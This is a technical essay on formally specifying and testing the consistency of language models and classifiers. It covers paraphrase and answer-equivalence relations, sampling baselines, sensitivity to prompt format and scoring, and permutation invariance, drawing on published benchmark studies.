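CheckList reports failure rates, but a single violation refutes a k-safety property, however many tests pass. Under one COMPAS rule, more prior offences must not lower the risk rating. For the neural network, the tool found an average of 0.5 violations per run of 5,000 tests, or five violations in ten runs. At least five of the runs therefore found none, even though the network violates the rule.

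A tester who draws 300 pairs independently and finds no violations can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent. If at least 1 per cent of pairs were violations, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. For n pairs, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level. This limit applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as those tested.

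The felony rule shows why this qualification matters. The tool tested it both by adding felonies and by removing them. The two versions are equivalent, because a pair in which the person with more felonies gets the lower rating violates both. When the tool added felonies, it found an average of 42.9 distinct violations per 5,000 tests of the neural network. When it removed them, it found none in 50,000 tests, which puts the rate below about 0.006 per cent for pairs drawn that way, even though every violation found by adding felonies also violates this version. The results probably differ because adding up to ten felonies to a real person's record produces records unlike any in the training data, while removing some does not.

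The lander's two requirements also apply the same rule in opposite directions. The tool found 124.5 distinct violations per 5,000 tests when it lowered the ground and 3,334.5 when it raised the ground.

Failure rates for language models depend just as much on the choice of tests. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three models from 2023 and 2024, and 18 per cent of the tests failed. But the failure rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, so a different selection would have given a different average. They checked 937 of the failures by hand, and many were false alarms, often because of the limits of the method.

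### Why "at most 5 per cent" has no k

Language models rarely satisfy a requirement without exceptions, so a weaker requirement might allow up to 5 per cent of pairs to disagree. Over an unlimited set of inputs, this weaker requirement is not a k-safety property for any k, and neither is the rule that a model must grant 30 per cent of applications.

Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about mean response time, where enough quick responses can always offset the slow ones observed. They call such a requirement hyperliveness, meaning that any finite set of observations fits some system that meets it.

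The disagreement rate is defined over an infinite numbered list of questions, each paired with one rewording. It is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of the first n pairs for which the model's two answers disagree.

1. Take any k runs of a model. They involve at most k of the pairs.
2. Imagine a second model that has the same k runs and gives matching answers on every other pair.
3. At most k of its first n pairs disagree, so the share is at most k/n, which approaches 0.
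4. The second model therefore meets the requirement, and the k runs cannot refute it.

For example, twenty runs might reveal ten disagreeing pairs. If all the other pairs agree, the share of disagreeing pairs drops to 5 per cent by the 200th pair and keeps falling. This argument works only if no single pair has much weight in the rate. If the rate were weighted by use and one question made up a tenth of all traffic, disagreement on that question alone would push the rate over the limit.

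Random samples can provide strong evidence about a rate. If 54 of 300 randomly chosen pairs disagree, a true rate of 5 per cent is very hard to believe, since we would then expect about 15. But a regulator who receives these runs has to trust that the tester chose the pairs at random rather than searching for bad ones. By contrast, two runs that violate a 2-safety property prove the violation however the tester found them.

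## When two prompts ask the same thing

Swapping one place name for another is a change that a program can make, but people who use a language model reword whole questions, and they expect the answer to stay the same. With p and q for two prompts and "~" for "asks the same thing", the requirement is

for all p, q: if p ~ q, then f(p) = f(q).

Deciding whether two answers agree is also difficult, so we assume for now that f(p) is short, such as a name, a number or "yes". In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the same requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where T is a rewording that preserves meaning. This is a 2-safety property, but no formal definition settles whether two prompts ask the same thing, whereas anyone can calculate whether two images lie within ε of each other. Anyone who reports two different answers as a violation must therefore first persuade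 others that p ~ q.

### Three meanings of "the same question"

People use "the same" for at least three relations between prompts. Two prompts are strictly synonymous if they have the same meaning in every respect, including tone and emphasis. They have the same truth conditions if the same literal answers are true in every possible situation. They make the same request in context if the same replies would satisfy the person asking, given who is asking, when and why.

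| Pair of prompts | Strictly synonymous | Same truth conditions | Same request in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bus seat 40 students? / Does the bus cram in 40 students? | no | yes | yes |
| Did the bank *reject* Ann's loan? / Did the bank reject *Ann's* loan? | no | yes | no |
| What is 12 × 15? / Would you be so kind as to tell me what 12 × 15 is? | no | no | yes |
| Who was the first person on Mars? / Has anyone been on Mars, and if so, who was first? | no | no | yes |

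The bus questions differ only in the speaker's attitude. In the bank questions, emphasis matters if the answer is no, because one person then wants to hear that the bank approved Ann's loan and the other wants to know whose loan it rejected. The polite request for 12 × 15 is literally a question about kindness, so "yes" is a true answer. "Who was the first person on Mars?" has no true literal answer because it wrongly presupposes that somebody has been there. The true literal answer to "Has anyone been on Mars?" is "no". A helpful reply to either Mars question would be that nobody has been there yet.

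Strict synonymy is too narrow to be useful. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) cites the linguist Eve Clark, who held that any two forms in a language differ in meaning. If she is right, ~ never holds between two different prompts, and every deterministic model satisfies the requirement vacuously.

Two prompts can be considered equivalent if they are the same request in context. This relation is closest to what users care about, but it depends on more than the words. "Who is the US president?" has different right answers in different years, so two identical prompts can be different requests. To make this relation usable, the input must include the date and any other relevant context.

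Linguists mostly accept approximate sameness of meaning. Bhagat and Hovy define quasi-paraphrases as sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce them. They applied each operation to about ten sentences and asked two judges whether the results were paraphrases. The approval rate was 100 per cent for turning a verb into a noun ("interrogated the suspects", "subjected the suspects to an interrogation"), 70 per cent for changing the tense, and 30 per cent for replacing a pilot with the plane. The judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

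Some of these operations would be unsuitable as an input relation for factual questions. One of them treats "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" as quasi-paraphrases. That may be acceptable for grouping news stories by subject, but a model that had to give the same answer to "Is Google in talks to buy YouTube?" and "Did Google buy YouTube?" would get one of them wrong whenever talks were still going on. Bhagat and Hovy conclude that which paraphrases are useful probably depends on the application.

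### A chain of small rewordings

Suppose an adult has painkillers that are dangerous in combination with alcohol, and lives in a country where wine is legal. Consider four prompts:

1. Is it safe for me to drink wine with these painkillers?
2. Is it OK for me to drink wine with these painkillers?
3. Am I allowed to drink wine with these painkillers?
4. Is it legal for me to drink wine with these painkillers?

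Many people would accept each prompt as a rewording of the one before, as "safe" changes to "OK", then "allowed", then "legal". But the right answer is no for the first prompt and yes for the last.

If a tester accepts all three links, exact invariance requires f(1) = f(2), f(2) = f(3) and f(3) = f(4), and therefore f(1) = f(4). A model that answers both the safety question and the legal question correctly must then fail at least one link, which we can establish without running a model. The same argument, with steps of length ε instead of rewordings, shows that a naively robust classifier must be constant, but here it applies only to prompts connected by such chains.

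Near-paraphrase is not transitive, because a prompt p can be close to q, and q to r, while p and r ask different things. Strict synonymy and sameness of truth conditions are transitive, because they require two prompts to match exactly in some respect. Each divides prompts into separate groups, and to be consistent a model only has to give one answer per group.

A formal definition of paraphrase can still fail to be transitive if it is loose. *Reluctant Paraphrase* counts two sentences as paraphrases if one is true in every possible world in which the other is true. By that definition, "Pat owns a pet" is a paraphrase of both "Pat owns a cat" and "Pat owns a dog", but those two are not paraphrases of each other. Comparing each rewording only with the original question does not help, because if two rewordings must both get the same answer as the original, they must also get the same answer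 as each other.

Chains like this occur in real data. The question site Quora published over 400,000 pairs of user questions, each labelled by whether one answer could serve both. In *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) looked for pairs labelled "different" that were connected by a chain of "same" labels, and found 90. Some were labelling mistakes, such as "What is the color of the sun?" and "What is the colour of the Sun?". Others do ask different things, such as "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?". The researchers assumed that paraphrase is transitive and changed all 90 labels to "same", so their corrected data treats the two marriage questions as equivalent. The count of 90 is a poor guide to how often transitivity fails, because the method can find a failure only where Quora had labelled both the pair of end questions and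 every link between them.

Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues (2018) tested transitivity more directly in *ComQA*, for which they paid people to sort real user questions into groups of paraphrases. They took 1,100 pairs of questions that workers had already matched to the same third question, and asked whether the two were paraphrases of each other. In 93.5 per cent of cases the answer was "paraphrase". The other 6.5 per cent could equally be failures of transitivity or labelling mistakes. When the researchers checked 600 pairs themselves, they disagreed with the workers on 3.4 per cent, and errors at that rate in each of the three labels linking a set of three questions would be enough to produce the whole 6.5 per cent.

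Results on longer chains of rewording conflict. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models told to keep the full meaning repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, and the texts quickly drifted from the originals. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for most models, similarity to the original fell at the first rewording and then held steady. Both experiments measured overall similarity, which would barely change if "safe" were replaced with "legal".

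### ParaRel and its hand-written templates

Nobody can write ~ down, so researchers use substitutes they can apply. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most careful early substitute, ParaRel. It is a set of 328 English sentence templates for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network first showed a television series. The researchers collected templates from earlier datasets and Wikipedia sentences, added their own, and had two more experts correct them and discard any they could not agree on. Graduate students accepted 95.5 per cent of a sample of 156 template pairs as paraphrases, after a second look at the pairs on which they had first disagreed with the researchers.

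The test takes a fact, puts its subject into every template for the relation, and has the model fill in the missing word from a list of candidates. "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should lead to the same network. To measure consistency, Elazar and colleagues used only the 31 relations for which each subject has a single correct answer, because a model asked for a neighbour of Greece could give two different answers that are both correct.

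The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which predate today's chatbots. The large version of BERT was the most consistent, giving matching answers for 61.1 per cent of template pairs. It got 48.1 per cent of facts right with the original wording and 29.5 per cent right with every wording. Its consistency was 92 per cent for facts about capital cities and 44 per cent for facts about owners. It gave the birthplace of the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the template.

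A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100 per cent consistent but 23.1 per cent accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on three relations to make its predictions for paraphrases more alike, and consistency on 25 other relations rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent. Without the part of the training that rewarded correct answers, consistency reached 80.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 per cent.

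Hand-written templates rarely contain absurd pairs, but they cover few wordings, on average fewer than nine per relation. Two templates can also mean the same thing for most subjects but not for all. ParaRel treats "is produced by" and "is created by" as equivalent, but one company may design a phone that another manufactures.

### Edit rules, generated rewordings and filters

Edit rules produce far more pairs. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) used rules that add typing errors, repeat or delete words, change the tense, or insert a negation. The negation rule turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". That pair is sound for their classifier, which only has to recognise that the user is asking whether they are talking to a human, but it would be a bad pair for a system that answers yes or no. They dropped the rule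 for medical questions because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" may belong in different classes. Someone therefore has to approve each rule for each task, but a bad rule is easy to spot because it produces the same error everywhere.

Language models write more natural rewordings, but their mistakes are less predictable. When Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "How long will I be contagious?", one result was "How many years will I be contagious?". Researchers therefore filter generated rewordings, and each filter replaces ~ with its own relation.

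Mutual entailment accepts two sentences if each follows from the other. Applied exactly, it would test whether they have the same truth conditions, so it would accept the two questions about Ann's loan and reject the polite request for 12 × 15. In practice, a trained model estimates entailment and the tester picks a threshold. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this makes the relation slightly inexact and no longer strictly transitive, so the order of comparison can affect how sentences are grouped, though this seldom caused visible problems.

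Human raters can judge whether two prompts make the same request if they are asked about the request directly. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked raters whether two prompts require the same task, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.78. But people disagree about borderline cases, and a majority vote hides this. In ComQA, all five workers agreed on 65.7 per cent of pairs, but they split three to two on 12.9 per cent, and those pairs still received a firm label.

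A filter can also check only that the correct answer stays the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one model reword benchmark problems and another discard any version that would not lead a reader to the original answer. Having the same correct answer is a transitive relation, and a model that answers two such prompts differently must be wrong at least once. But the relation also holds between "What is 7 + 5?" and "How many months are in a year?", so the generator has to stay close to the original wording. This filter is also useless when nobody knows the correct answer.

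Thakur and colleagues found that the model Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of 500 school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording tried. The second figure depends heavily on the number of wordings, which averaged 20 per problem. An independent 4 to 5 per cent chance of error on each wording would account for the entire fall. Some of those errors could come from faulty rewordings, which nobody checked by hand. When other models did the filtering and grading, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9 to 36.2 per cent. In the paper's illustration, Phi-4 fails a reworded problem about the thickness of four books by replying that it has too little information. The rewording shown consists of questions and gives none of the thicknesses, so Phi-4's reply was correct if the full prompt also omits them.

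### What a proof about vectors covers

Casadio and colleagues also tried to prove invariance. In their classifier, an embedding E turns a sentence into a vector of m numbers, and a small network N assigns that vector to a class. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors. A verifier can prove that N assigns the same class to every vector in a region, as it would for a region around an image. If the region contains the vectors of a question and all its rewordings, the proof covers them all.

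E gives every sentence a vector, but most vectors belong to no sentence. Suppose, with m = 2, that "Are you a robot?" lies at (0.2, 0.6) and "Am I speaking with a person?" at (0.4, 0.3). The smallest box around them also has corners at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), which may not correspond to any sentence. In 30 dimensions, a box has over a billion corners. A proof can therefore cover infinitely many vectors without covering any new sentence. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences, a trade-off that Casadio and colleagues measured.

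A region can also contain sentences that ask something different. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If E puts this sentence inside the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

Casadio and colleagues reduced both problems by drawing boxes around the vectors of a sentence and its generated rewordings, and rotating the boxes to fit more tightly. Networks trained on these boxes were easier to verify, and the boxes captured more unseen rewordings than regions of a fixed radius did. Computing a sentence's vector shows whether a region covers it, but there is no way to list the sentences a region contains, because E cannot be inverted. The relation "both vectors lie in this region" is formal, but it only approximates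 "asks the same thing".

### Thirteen models on reworded questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, that GPT-4.1-mini judged to ask for something different, or that failed a test of mutual entailment. People checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. The models answered without random sampling. The table shows how often three of the models were right with the original wording, and the share of questions for which rewording changed the grade.

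| Benchmark | GPT-4.1: right | GPT-4.1: grade varies | Qwen 3 32B: right | Qwen 3 32B: grade varies | Llama 3 8B: right | Llama 3 8B: grade varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 32.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 21.0% | 65.2% | 25.8% | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 16.5% | 77.8% | 34.0% |
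| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 7.7% | 92.5% | 12.3% | 30.0% | 24.3% |

Average accuracy hides most of this variation. GPT-4.1's grade varied on almost a third of SimpleQA questions, but gains and losses cancelled out, so its accuracy across all wordings was 37.4 per cent, less than a percentage point below its original score. On the factual benchmarks, the grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers counted as agreement, and the true rate of differing answers must be higher. A low rate can also be uninformative. Llama 3.1 8B's grade varied on only 4.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions, but the model declined to answer about 95 per cent of the questions.

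Faulty rewordings probably explain part of these figures. If each question had five rewordings and 5 per cent of all rewordings were faulty, 23 per cent of questions would have at least one faulty rewording. But faulty rewordings can't explain why Llama 3 8B varied more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 on the same school problems. Faghih and colleagues also report that their conclusions didn't change when they used a stricter filter with several judges.

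The newest models in that study date from 2025, and studies of later models seem more reassuring. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports high consistency on 15 questions about bird flu, each in five formulations. However, the formulations mainly varied how the model should reason, and the scores measure similarity of meaning between whole answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts, kept only rewordings that two judges accepted on every criterion, and found no reliable shift in how often four models put protecting one party first. But an overall rate can stay the same while many individual answers change, as with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Newer models may still be more consistent, but neither study tests exact invariance.

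### Whether this is still a specification

One can object that a requirement containing "asks the same thing" isn't a specification. Anyone who can compare two forms can confirm a violation from two runs of a credit model, but two answers from a language model prove a violation only to people who accept that the prompts ask the same thing, and the developer can always reply that they don't. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, concedes that if two of its own prompts turn out not to be equivalent, a model that answers both correctly looks unstable. The chain from "safe" to "legal" shows a further problem, because if the relation treats enough prompts as equivalent, a model can comply only by answering some of them wrongly.

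Still, most useful specifications contain a term that somebody has to judge. Local robustness around a photograph of a panda has a precise ε, but a person supplied the label "panda". *SemantEq* (2026) treats two formal mathematical statements as having the same meaning when a chain of permitted steps connects them, which makes the relation transitive by construction. But the permitted steps depend on a library of approved links between statements, and approving those links takes mathematical judgement. The formula for paraphrase invariance also limits the dispute to whether p ~ q. Once people agree that it holds, different answers to p and q are a violation.

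The objection seems to hold for the general requirement, but not once someone has specified which prompts count as asking the same thing. For example, a published list of prompt pairs that raters approved for a stated use before anyone ran the model is an ordinary 2-safety specification. Whoever compiles the list can check it for chains of pairs that connect prompts needing different answers, and remove pairs until no such chain remains. However, the specification doesn't cover users' prompts whose wording isn't on the list.

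## When two answers count as the same

A language model rarely gives identical replies to two prompts, even when they mean the same thing. One reply may be a single word and the other a paragraph. Before calling the pair a violation, a tester needs an output relation that defines when two replies agree. The same pair often agrees under one commonly used relation but not under another.

### One pair of answers, five output relations

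In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model several times when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the answers were "BSkyB's digital service was launched in 1998" and "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998".

| Output relation | Do the two answers agree? |
|---|---|
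| Exact match of the whole text | No |
| Match of an extracted final answer | Yes if the program extracts the year, no if it extracts the full date |
| Same label (correct or incorrect) | Yes if the reference answer is "1998", possibly no if it is "1 October 1998" |
| Mutual entailment | No, because the date implies the year but the year does not imply the date |
| Verdict of a model acting as judge | Depends on whether its instructions tell it to ignore extra detail |

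Farquhar and colleagues group answers by mutual entailment, so their method separated these two and treated the model as uncertain. They consider this a mistake here, because the exact day is probably irrelevant to the question, but note that the distinction would be right in other contexts.

Checking for mutual entailment also requires the question, since "Paris" on its own is not a claim. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar therefore join each answer to its question, then use a trained classifier to check whether two question-answer pairs follow from each other. The classifier was right on 92.7 per cent of 300 hand-labelled samples from a trivia dataset. On another dataset, its accuracy fell to 61 per cent because many of the answers were nonsense. Those answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable words more common.

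Rewording a question can reverse its correct answer. "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" request the same information in context, but a consistent model answers "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Exact match would count this as a violation. The output relation therefore has to depend on the questions as well as the answers, which Boetius and Leue's version of the general formula allows.

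A language model used as a judge can handle all these cases if its instructions are good, but its verdicts can depend on their wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and choosing the better response is harder than checking whether two answers match. Still, a developer accused of a violation can reasonably ask whether the judge would give the same verdict under differently worded instructions.

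### Grouping answers

A "close enough" relation between answers is not transitive, and neither is near-paraphrase between prompts. A tester might ask what year a bridge opened and treat answers as the same if they are at most a year apart. Then 1998 matches 1999, and 1999 matches 2000, but 1998 does not match 2000.

This matters when testers sort answers into groups and count them. To save time, the program in *Semantic Uncertainty* compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. For the years 1998, 1999 and 2000, this method gives one group if 1999 comes first. If the years arrive in ascending order, it puts 2000 in a separate group, and if they arrive in descending order, it puts 1998 in one. Another method, which groups all answers linked by a chain of matches, gives one group in any order.

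Grouping can also stop the requirement from being a k-safety property. Suppose a model meets the requirement if the chain method puts all its answers to equivalent prompts in one group. The answers 1998 and 2000 seem to violate this, but another rewording might produce 1999, which would link them. If the supply of rewordings is unlimited, no finite set of answers can prove a violation, as with a requirement on an average. A tester can avoid this by comparing the two answers directly or by fixing the groups before running the model.

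Methods that group real answers also differ. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several methods with a human rater. Where the rater had put all answers to a question in one group, an entailment classifier kept 89 per cent of pairs together, a language model judging entailment kept 80 per cent, and a method based on embeddings kept 79 per cent. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) favours embeddings because entailment can separate two correct descriptions of heating ice that give the details in a different order. But similarity between embeddings is a matter of degree, so deciding whether two answers count as the same requires a threshold, and any threshold allows chains like the one from 1998 to 2000.

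### Two answers to an unchanged prompt

Most deployed systems sample their answers, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A tester who compares two wordings therefore needs to measure how often two answers to the same prompt differ, as a baseline.

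For a yes-or-no question, let a and b be the probabilities of "yes" under two wordings. One sample from each wording disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two samples from the same wording disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) for the first wording and 2b(1 − b) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two same-wording probabilities from the cross-wording probability leaves (a − b)².

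| a and b | Most likely answers | Samples from different wordings disagree | Samples from the same wording disagree, on average | Difference in probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | same | 18.5% | 17.5% | 0.10 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | different | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.04 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | different | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.90 |

If we compare the most likely answers, we find a violation in the second row but not in the first, even though the wording changes the probabilities more in the first. Comparing single samples shows almost nothing in either row, because the effect of the wording is tiny compared with the baseline. Only comparing the distributions measures the effect directly, and this requires either the model's probabilities or many samples.

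The most likely text can also differ from the most likely meaning. Suppose a model answers "Rome" with probability 0.4, "Paris" with 0.35 and "It's Paris" with 0.25. The most likely text is "Rome", but the model gives an answer that means Paris 60 per cent of the time. The distribution over meanings is therefore the one that matters to users, and computing it requires deciding which texts mean the same thing.

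Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured the baseline for two sizes of Llama 3.1 that answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. They drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to an edited version. To estimate the difference chance alone would produce, they pooled the twenty answers for each patient, split them at random into two sets of ten, and repeated this 10,000 times. Rewriting the text in an uncertain or colourful style changed the answers by more than chance on all three questions for both models. Swapping the patient's gender did so on two questions for the larger model and none for the smaller. On one of those questions, the swap changed both models' answers by almost the same amount, but the change exceeded chance only for the larger model, because its repeated answers varied less.

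Even a change that exceeds this baseline may not come from the feature the tester meant to study. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the answer changed in 14.9 per cent of cases, compared with 14.1 per cent when they paraphrased a single sentence. The gender-swap figure mostly reflects sensitivity to any edit, though without the paraphrase comparison it would look like evidence of gender bias.

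Some effects of wording are clearly larger than sampling noise. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score progress on an instructed task from images. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 across ten repeated calls with the same instruction, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives weaker evidence. It attributes a rise in the number of distinct answers to the use of more paraphrases, but that number can never fall as a tester collects more answers, and with sampling it would also tend to grow if the prompt stayed the same.

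### Formatting changes and the scoring dispute

Researchers disagree about how much wording matters, partly because they score answers differently. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, they searched over 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

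These models are now old, but the way Sclar and colleagues scored them is still in dispute. For their main results, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other options, without reading the model's reply. When they checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring methods cause much of the measured sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, taking the most probable token every time to remove sampling noise. They then compared the usual automatic scores with those from a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked each written reply against the correct answer. When they scored Gemma 2 on school science questions by the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from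 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable with the judge, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means identical rankings).

The templates suggest how this happens. One requires the model to reply with "I have chosen option" and a letter, so a scorer that looks for a bare letter at the start would give a low score to a model that follows the instructions. For questions about stories, the automatic score measured shared words, so "Fifty years" scored only 0.5 against the reference "50 years". By the same measure, "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 against "1 October 1998", although the two dates can't both be right.

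Two further results support the argument. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally stable with either method. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama 2 from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the improvement does not depend on newer models. But Hua and colleagues did not rescore the 53 tasks of the 2023 study, so nobody knows how much of its spread would remain.

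Hua and colleagues' human labels are less reassuring than their average scores. Three annotators graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. The grade stayed the same for 73 per cent of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have little effect, but it changed for the other 80. A few of these changes may be labelling errors, and the mathematics templates also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Average scores can hide changes because gains and losses can cancel out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on reworded questions.

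### Measurements from 2026

More recent work confirms that scoring matters a great deal. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations that varied the prompt format, scoring method and order of the options. The accuracy of gemma4-31b ranged from 31 to 89 per cent. The models averaged 75 per cent accuracy in the standard configuration. Only 31 per cent of questions were answered correctly under every scoring method, and 40 per cent under every prompt format. The 40 per cent figure suggests that format also matters, but a program rather than a judge extracted the answers, so some of the failures may be correct answers that the program misread.

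*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that probability scores also depend on how the answer options are worded. In the paper, scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase brought the English and Spanish scores of four large open models closer together.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 5.7 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The drop was at most 1.2 points for the six open models in the main comparison. Typing errors and similar changes to words lowered every model's accuracy more, by between 6 and 10 points. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are correct.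 This estimate is an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once, so it includes any sampling noise.

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check against. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent creatures and had judges score their novelty. Mistral Large 4's mean score was 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one of five rewordings. With only ten responses per rewording, some of this gap could be noise. The rewordings also differ in meaning, since one says that the creature evolved on its planet and the original does not.

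### What each side has shown

The evidence that models are robust mostly concerns average accuracy and the ranking of models. When a judge grades the answers, both are often stable across templates, which is what someone choosing a model from a leaderboard needs to know, but this doesn't establish exact invariance. If the templates are equivalent and the labels are right, the human labels in *Flaw or Artifact?* are evidence against exact invariance, because an answer that is correct under one template and incorrect under another has changed.

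Averaging over more wordings does not settle the dispute either, because the scoring method still affects the result however many wordings a tester tries. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes this effect from random variation between wordings, which averages out.

The large spreads under strict scoring can still reflect real failures. If a hospital's software reads only the first letter of each reply, a model that writes "B" for one prompt and "The answer is B" for another will cause an error, even though a person would accept both replies. Strict matching is the right output relation here because a lenient judge would miss the error.

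## Changing the order of the input

Many prompts contain a list whose order should not matter, such as the options of a multiple-choice question or the members of a set. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but answered wrongly when the set was written as (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). The two prompts contain the same words and differ only in the order of the list, so nobody has to judge whether one is a faithful paraphrase of the other.

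### An exact relation between prompts

A permutation is a rule for rearranging a list, such as "exchange the second and third items". Permutations form a group: leaving the list unchanged is a permutation, every permutation can be undone, and applying two in succession gives another permutation. Being a reordering is therefore an equivalence relation. In particular, if list a is a reordering of b, and b is a reordering of c, then a is a reordering of c. Small rewordings lack this property, since a chain of them can lead from "safe" to "legal". A program can check whether two lists are reorderings of each other by sorting both and comparing the results.

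Suppose a prompt consists of a fixed part q, such as an instruction and a question, and items x₁ to xₙ. Permutation invariance requires:

for all q, x₁, …, xₙ and every permutation π: f(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = f(q, x_π(1), …, x_π(n)).

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the same definition for functions of a list of numbers. Permutation invariance is a 2-safety property.

The requirement applies only to the output. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines models that solve a problem correctly although their internal representations depend on the order of the problem's parts. These models can satisfy the requirement if a run includes only the input and the answer, but not if it also includes the network's internal values and those must match too.

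### From neighbouring swaps to every order

To prove that a model gives the same output for all 24 orders of four items, it is enough to show that swapping two neighbours never changes the output. A list of four has only three pairs of neighbours, so the proof does not need a separate argument for each order.

1. Take any two orders a and b of the same items.
2. Find b's first item in a, and exchange it with the item in front of it until it reaches the front.
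3. Do the same for b's second item, stopping at the second place, and continue until a has become b.
4. No exchange changed the output, so f(a) = f(b).

For ten items, nine such statements replace the 3,628,799 needed to cover every rearrangement of the list separately. The walk from a cat to a dog used the same kind of chain to show that a naively robust classifier must be constant. Here the chain proves only the intended property, because all the prompts in it should get the same answer.

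The three statements must hold at every input, including lists that are already rearranged. A tester who tries only the three swaps of the original list sees 4 of the 24 orders, and will pass a model that fails only when the list is reversed. Testing one question completely still takes 24 runs.

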